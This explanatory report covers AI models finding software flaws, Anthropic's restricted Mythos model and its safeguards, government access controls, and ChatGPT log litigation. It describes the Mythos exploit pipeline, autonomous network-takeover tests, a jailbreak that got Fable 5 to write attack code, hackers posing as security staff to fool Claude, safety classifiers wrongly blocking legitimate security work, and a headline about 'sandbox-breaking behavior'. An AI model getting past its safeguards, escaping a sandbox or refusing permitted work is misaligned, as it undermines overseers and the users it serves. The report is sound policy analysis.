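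More money would help, since PHP has only one full-time employee, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security problems*. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) received a grant to set up a security team, which allowed several people to work full time on the October fix. Companies that earn billions from websites built on PHP could easily pay for more. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme, but access to a model increases the number of flaws found faster than the number of people available to judge them.

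### Should governments keep vulnerabilities secret?

Intelligence agencies look for vulnerabilities too. An agency that finds one can report it to the software's maker, which protects everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. Writing for EFF, Guariglia argued that the US government should commit fully to reporting them. His main reason is that anyone can observe a vulnerability in a program, so others may find it independently. AI makes this more likely, and keeping a vulnerability secret protects nobody if rivals also know about it.

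More searchers can greatly raise the chance that someone finds a flaw. That chance follows the same formula as repeated prompt injections, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance that one team finds a particular flaw within a year and n is the number of teams searching independently. With p = 1%, five expert teams together have about a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If cheap AI allows 200 teams to search equally well, the chance rises to 87%. In reality, the searches are not independent because many teams use the same models, so 200 teams may do little better than 20 on a flaw that those models tend to miss. But if an agency found its flaw with a model that anyone can rent, other customers are especially likely to find it too.

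Estimates from before the current AI models differ widely on how often someone else finds the same vulnerability. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret vulnerabilities and found that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of them within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20%. Over five years, the chance of rediscovery is 25% at a yearly rate of 5.7%, and 67% at a yearly rate of 20%.

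Part of the difference comes from the data. RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody published it, so it missed flaws that two agencies were both keeping secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products for which companies pay rewards, so unusually many people were searching them for flaws. Neither rate necessarily applies today, as PHP2Shell illustrates. Versions with the flaws had been in use since 2012, and then three teams reported the same root cause within two weeks. However, the teams shared a clue, and Calif and OpenAI also shared a programme.

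Guariglia's own examples are weaker evidence for rediscovery. EternalBlue was an attack on Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept for years. Hackers obtained and published it in 2017, and a month later criminals used it in WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted British hospitals. A Chinese group had also copied another NSA tool, EpMe. In both cases, others obtained the agency's work instead of finding the flaw themselves. The examples still support EFF's conclusion, because they show that an agency can lose control of the attack tools it keeps.

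The US government replies that it already reports most of the flaws it finds. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules have been public since 2017, agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to the public, including the chance that others will find it. According to the US intelligence director's office, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had earlier decided to keep secret. The office did not say how many the government still held, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the total the 39 represent.

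Officials also argue that keeping some flaws secret is worth the risk. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or reveal even more dangerous flaws. Rival governments would not disclose the flaws they know about in return. Some cryptographers who oppose weakened encryption think that police who need to read a suspect's messages should break into that person's phone through an existing flaw, because alternatives such as client-side scanning could make everyone's phone less secure.

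These arguments are strongest for a flaw in a product that few ordinary people use, and weakest for one like PHP2Shell. AI could also reduce what agencies lose by disclosing. If finding a new vulnerability costs $25, an agency can replace one it has disclosed. But it may also feel pressure to collect more vulnerabilities, because each will stay secret for a shorter time.

### Faster updates and safer languages

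EFF wants governments to shorten the patch gap on their own systems. Guariglia recommends keeping accurate lists of equipment, installing updates promptly and retiring systems that nobody maintains. An agency that did not know which of its servers ran PHP could not have updated them on 21 October. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows.

Updating quickly also has risks, because a faulty update can disable the systems it was meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Large organisations often test an update on a few machines first. This is sensible for most updates, but there is little time for testing when an attacker can work out a flaw from its fix within days.

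Guariglia also wants public money for software in memory-safe languages, such as Rust. These languages automatically prevent most errors like those in PHP2Shell. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it. He attributes at least 65% of software vulnerabilities to the lack of this protection, but the figure comes from studies of large C and C++ programs, so the share for all software is probably lower. The WordPress attack began with an SQL injection, which Rust would not have prevented. Rewriting PHP would also run into the problem that delayed its fix, because thousands of extensions depend on how PHP works now.

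### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years, which should help people whose devices now stop receiving them much sooner.

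Supporters expect the reports to warn authorities early enough to alert hospitals or power companies before an attack spreads. Dozens of security experts and organisations, including EFF, objected to the plan in a 2023 open letter. Manufacturers would have to tell dozens of government bodies about flaws that had no fix yet. Some of those governments might use the information for spying, and hackers would have a strong reason to break into the database. The experts also feared that a 24-hour deadline would interrupt work on a fix, and that researchers would hesitate to report flaws to companies that had to pass them on.

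The final law answers some of these objections. It requires only general information about the flaw, not a working attack, and the national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases. The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. PHP2Shell would not have qualified in August or September, because only researchers were known to have exploited it. Volunteers who publish free software without a business behind it are exempt, and organisations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. But a company that sells a firewall containing PHP must report once it has reliable evidence of a break-in, even if only volunteers can write the fix.

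## Claude Mythos and the limits on who may use it

Reporting duties apply once somebody knows about a flaw, but a company that builds a model good at finding flaws can act earlier by choosing who may use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them were to find and fix flaws before other models caught up, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

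*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a main reason for the restriction was the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks.

### What the model found

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic searched open-source programs:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
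2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a serious flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, so that they don't all report the same flaw. Each copy reads the code, forms a suspicion, runs the program to test it and writes a report.
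4. Another copy reads the reports and discards trivial ones.
5. Human contractors check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the people who maintain the program.

The oldest flaw the company described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. Computers number the data they exchange, and the numbers eventually start again from zero, as the hours on a clock do. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round. On a clock, eight is five hours before one and five hours after three, so it would count as both before one and after three. The programmers had assumed that no number could come both before an earlier point and after a later one. OpenBSD also did not check for numbers far outside the expected range, so an attacker could send one from about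 halfway round that did both. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in a list, try to attach a new entry to it, and crash.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run would succeed.

Another example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. The line fails only when a single video frame consists of 65,536 pieces, far more than the handful used in real videos. Anthropic did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

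Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the test. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way to take over a program and had a working exploit the next morning.

Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but those reports may not represent the thousands that nobody had yet reviewed. Outsiders could check little at first, because maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws that Anthropic had to keep the details secret. The company instead published hashes of some of its reports. When it later releases one of these reports, anyone can calculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic already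 had the report in April, though not that the report is correct.

*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. InfoQ (2026) reports 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical, evidently in a different set of software.

### Independent tests and disputed claims

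The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, published as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

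AISI had given the model a way into the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

A later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

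In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. The research group combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure exploit building. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

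The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was more than three and a half times the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already used several AI tools, and their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools had. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves human reviewers time.

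Meserole, whose Frontier Model Forum represents Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers, told Congress that the new abilities followed the existing trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025 researchers had predicted that the best model would score 87% on a well-known programming test by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. That test measures ordinary software work, while Epoch AI's index mostly measures the ability to build exploits. Meserole and Epoch AI can both be right if general programming ability improved steadily and the ability to build exploits jumped.

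### From selected partners to a public version

On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and ENISA also reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). At the time, Anthropic still said it lacked the safeguards to offer models of this class to the public, CyberScoop reported.

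A week later, Anthropic released one. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, in which separate AI programs called classifiers check for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity classifiers, only to Glasswing partners.

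Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a range of forbidden abilities. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one, and wants to make the search slow and expensive enough that the company can notice in time.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, it again offered one model under two names, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply and pass its checks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

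### The order that switched both models off

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a few hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. The order, which CyberScoop calls "scaled-back", relies on developers volunteering to let the government test powerful models before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about vulnerabilities.

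Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

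The reason was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic repeated the test with other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it names the models it tested.

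Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the shutdown is hard to justify in hindsight, although officials had to decide before the tests were complete. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations that the government had approved.

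Since then, Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. It said it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and public procedures. The directive came with no specific explanation and did not distinguish between a foreign spy and the security team of a German hospital. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would require many people to show a passport to use a chatbot.

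### What applicants must show

Since October, security professionals have applied for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
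| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration details and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a small testing company without formal accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

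Members must also protect their own accounts. For example, the keys that let programs use the model must currently expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, and anything that causes physical damage.

People outside the programme can still use Claude to review code, look for flaws in their own programs and sort security alerts. The classifiers may stop them from using it to analyse malware or check whether an exploit works.

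OpenAI uses a similar two-tier system, which it calls Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting individual researchers as well as organisations. It also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's generally available models have helped defenders too. Calif, for example, used one to find PHP2Shell.

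### How often the safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average covers all users, most of whom never do security work. If 4 sessions in 100 concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall rate could still be under 5%. Anthropic has not given a separate rate for security professionals.

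Their own reports suggest it was high at first. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including one to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, according to SC Media. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The classifier it added in June to satisfy the government flagged even more harmless programming work.

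*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the latest version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early tests, and that Anthropic says its protection is as strong as before. If so, more than half of the requests the previous version blocked did not need to be blocked.

### Does restricting access make people safer?

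The argument for restriction depends on three claims:

- The model gives attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.
- Keeping it from them gives defenders time to fix their software.
- Vetting can tell defenders from attackers.

The tests by AISI and Epoch AI support the claim about attackers' abilities, at least for building exploits in spring 2026. But the advantage was temporary, since a model seven months ahead of the trend in April would be level with it by November. Open-weight models follow some months behind the best ones, and nobody can withdraw them. Many attackers don't need the best model, as the break-ins with ARTEX and cheap DeepSeek models showed. Restriction matters most for attacks that require finding new flaws in well-protected software, which weaker models do less well.

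Defenders gained nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The classifiers extended this head start, because even after the release the public could not use the model's full hacking abilities. It is less certain whether defenders used the time well, because fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that expected defenders to be "overwhelmed" in the near term. In August, Anthropic offered open-source developers $35 million worth of free use to help them fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

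Vetting is the weakest part of the argument. It would stop the simple trick hackers used in 2025, when they told Claude that they worked for a security company. It is less effective against dishonest employees, stolen accounts and resellers like those that distillers used. The risk also grows with the number of approved organisations. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Even so, a stolen Mythos account is less dangerous than a stolen copy of the model, because Anthropic can watch how the account is used and close it.

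Monitoring accounts creates risks for honest users. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from models of this class for 30 days, with some exceptions for businesses. It says it uses them only for safety and logs every time an employee looks at them. A security team's records may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems, which a thief or a spy agency would want to know about. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control.

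Vetting also excludes people who have done nothing wrong. A consultant who works alone cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled, and so may be unable to use Claude to write an exploit that would convince a sceptical company to fix a flaw. In October Anthropic said that it also considers the laws of an applicant's country, the risk that someone could force the applicant to share access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, since China, for example, requires companies to report new vulnerabilities to its government within two days. But a researcher who protects activists in such a country may need the model more than a bank in New York, and has no influence over the laws that count against the application.

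Small organisations face a more practical barrier. A town's water company can apply for Defense Access, but it needs someone who knows how to use it. Meserole named water, healthcare and local government among the sectors where poorly defended operators are most at risk from AI-assisted attacks.

### Permits, monitoring or stronger software

The June directive raised the question of whether developers should need the government's permission to release a powerful model. Supporters of a permit can point out that Anthropic alone decided in April that its model was too dangerous to sell and in June that it was safe enough. A less careful company could have released a model with the same abilities and no safeguards.

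EFF takes the opposite approach. Guariglia asked Congress for "carefully targeted laws" that leave people free to use AI tools for beneficial purposes. His security proposals, such as faster updates and safer programming languages, would help protect the software that attackers target, whichever model they use, including a foreign one that no US permit could stop. If publishing code is speech, as EFF argues, a permit to publish an open-weight model would resemble a permit to publish a book. The shutdown of Fable 5 gives opponents of permits another argument, since officials withdrew a product from everyone over abilities that other models already had.

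Strengthening software takes years, however, and Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in weeks. Supporters of restriction can accept all of EFF's proposals and still want to delay attackers while governments carry out those proposals. Vetting users would not help if someone stole the model's weights, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, has asked the White House to strengthen their protection.

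### Legal protection for people who test AI

Outsiders can check a developer's safeguards only if they can test them without being sued or banned. Two US laws worry researchers most. The first, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who uses an ordinary account to ask a chatbot forbidden questions probably commits no crime under the Act. The court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of authorised access.

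Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not protect someone who investigates whether a model gives women worse medical advice.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to get around technical protections on copyrighted works, including software. The government reviews exemptions every three years, and one protects good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another exemption for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because the main obstacle was companies' control over accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not change.

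Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for this earlier that year, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, and not to close their accounts. Because companies worry that criminals would also claim to be researchers, independent bodies such as universities would vouch for people, or researchers could appeal against a ban. This also involves vetting, but the company whose product is being tested would no longer be the only judge.

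In 2025 Longpre and many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a report to a single company may leave other companies' models exposed.

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme through which researchers can report jailbreaks. It is also working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a scale for rating them. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. But a developer has an obvious interest in giving low scores to flaws in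 its own product, and a rival that reports a flaw may want it scored high.

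## ChatGPT conversation records

Conversation records that help a provider catch attackers can also end up with people users never expected to read them. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to build AI models, and other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. The newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and much of the evidence was in the conversations of users who had no part in the lawsuit.

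### The order to keep deleted conversations

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 the newspapers complained that these deletions were destroying evidence. Ona Wang, the New York magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make the company keep everything. She asked whether it could set the deleted conversations apart or anonymize them.

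By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order, and the newspapers' figures suggested that it was deleting a significant number of conversations. *Order* (Wang, 2025) therefore required OpenAI, from 13 May on, to preserve and store separately everything it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. But OpenAI also had to keep conversations that people deleted for other reasons, such as those about an illness or a divorce.

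The two sides later agreed to end the duty for conversations deleted from 26 September 2025 onward. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A conversation that someone in Ohio deleted in July 2025 could therefore remain in storage.

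### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

In US lawsuits, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and education customers.

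OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to remove identifying details and hand over all 20 million. She reasoned that conversations reproducing articles were relevant to the newspapers' claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. For example, it may help OpenAI if people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news.

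OpenAI (2025) objected that the users had no say in the case and no chance to protect their privacy. It proposed finding copied passages by searching for matching runs of words, and using automatic classifiers to count the kinds of activity in the other conversations. The newspapers' own estimates implied that only 0.001 to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had let the Times withhold its employees' AI conversations. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company argued that courts do not let people who sue Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

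The newspapers replied that OpenAI had broken an agreement to provide the whole sample. OpenAI denied making such an agreement. The newspapers also objected that agreeing on search terms with OpenAI could reveal how their lawyers were preparing the case. They had some reason to want to examine the conversations themselves, because a search for matching words can miss a close paraphrase.

Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an appeals court ruling that limited the disclosure of wiretapped phone calls. Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, whereas the calls had been secretly recorded. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* lists the safeguards he found adequate: reducing the sample from billions, removing identifying details, and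 restricting by court order who could see the conversations. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that standard, OpenAI could not win just by showing that its proposal would have protected users better.

### Why removing names does not make conversations anonymous

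OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. The company told the court that the process was not designed to remove other private content, such as medical details, finances or confidential computer code. Trade secrets can therefore remain in the records even after the details identifying the user are removed.

The remaining details can also identify the writer. Suppose a conversation shows that the writer lives in a town of 30,000, teaches at a school and has a rare illness. If 1 in 100 residents are teachers and 1 in 1,000 have the illness, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of teachers in the town with the illness is 30,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.3. Anyone who finds such a teacher there has probably found the writer.

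In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users with their names replaced by numbers. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. OpenAI cited this in court when arguing against giving the newspapers its users' conversations.

AI makes this kind of detective work easier. In 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li used language models with web search to analyze interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and in some cases the person interviewed.

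A court order restricts what the newspapers' lawyers and experts can publish from the conversations they read. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. These rules make misuse less likely, but a reader could still recognise someone they know.

### The position now

OpenAI first provided the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had blacked out over 19 billion passages, more than a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI provided a fuller version in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations, from before it introduced a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two sides still had to discuss how to protect users'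 privacy (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

In July the newspapers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not easily search conversations, although it had tools to do so and already held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. They also say it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, so it had to replace more than a million in the sample. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). If the newspapers are right, the order overrode many users' wish to delete their conversations and still did not preserve all the evidence.

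Both sides asked Stein in September to decide central questions without a trial. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The newspapers say the deletions and replacements skewed the sample. The count is hard to compare with their earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200 because that estimate covered relevant conversations, not only exact copies.

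*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Stein had not ruled on fair use by 2 November. Stein gave the newspapers until 25 November to seek a ruling without trial on ChatGPT's answers and its use of articles retrieved from the web. The last reply would be due on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases.

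### How providers look for misuse

A provider that kept no conversations would have none to hand over, but it would also find it harder to notice attackers. By examining accounts, Anthropic discovered in 2025 that hackers were using Claude for espionage. As with distillation, the pattern across many requests can reveal misuse that no single request does. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules.

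Neither company has people read every conversation. At OpenAI, automated tools look for signs of prohibited use, and trained staff review some of the flagged conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. It said it was not reporting people at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy.

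The classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude can also flag an account for Anthropic's safety team. The company uses a program called Clio to find misuse that nobody has thought to look for. A model summarises conversations without personal details and groups similar summaries, so an analyst can notice an unusual group without reading everyone's messages. But the safety team may have to read the original conversations when it investigates particular accounts.

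AI companies can keep flagged conversations much longer than others. Anthropic normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days, but it can keep those that its systems flag as violations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI also makes exceptions to its 30-day limit for security and legal reasons, and it doesn't specify a maximum. A novelist's conversation may therefore be kept longer because a classifier flagged a murder scene.

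US law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report threats of violence. Anthropic's policies also allow it to give police a user's data in an emergency that risks death or serious injury. Police can demand records with a warrant or other legal order.

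### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert Canadian police. The company decided that the conversations did not meet its standard at the time for reporting a user to police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

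OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. In a letter to the Canadian government, it promised the police a direct contact and looser criteria for reporting users to them, which no longer require a user to have revealed a target, method and time. It said it would have reported the banned account under the new rules.

Supporters of a legal duty to report argue that banning a user protects the company's service but not the people in danger, since the user can open another account or use another service. Sometimes only the provider has seen the warning. Since the 1976 ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A law could also set one public standard, so that the decision to report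 would not depend on which company's staff read the conversation.

Opponents reply that a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer sees only text and may not be able to tell whether it is a plan, a story or an unwanted thought. As with scanning for illegal images, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service has a billion users and 100 are planning an attack. If the software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the others, it flags about 10,000 innocent people. If reviewers clear 99% of these and recognise every real threat, the police receive about 190 reports, of which 90 are correct. Human review makes the reports far more useful, but it requires strangers to read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people.

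A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and fear of one may keep people from asking for help. A company that faces a fine for every missed threat, but no penalty for a false report, will probably report too much. A government that treats criticism as a threat to public order could also use the duty to report against dissidents.

It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns and later returned them. Opponents can argue that the police knew of the danger, but supporters can reply that the conversations might have led them to take that history more seriously.

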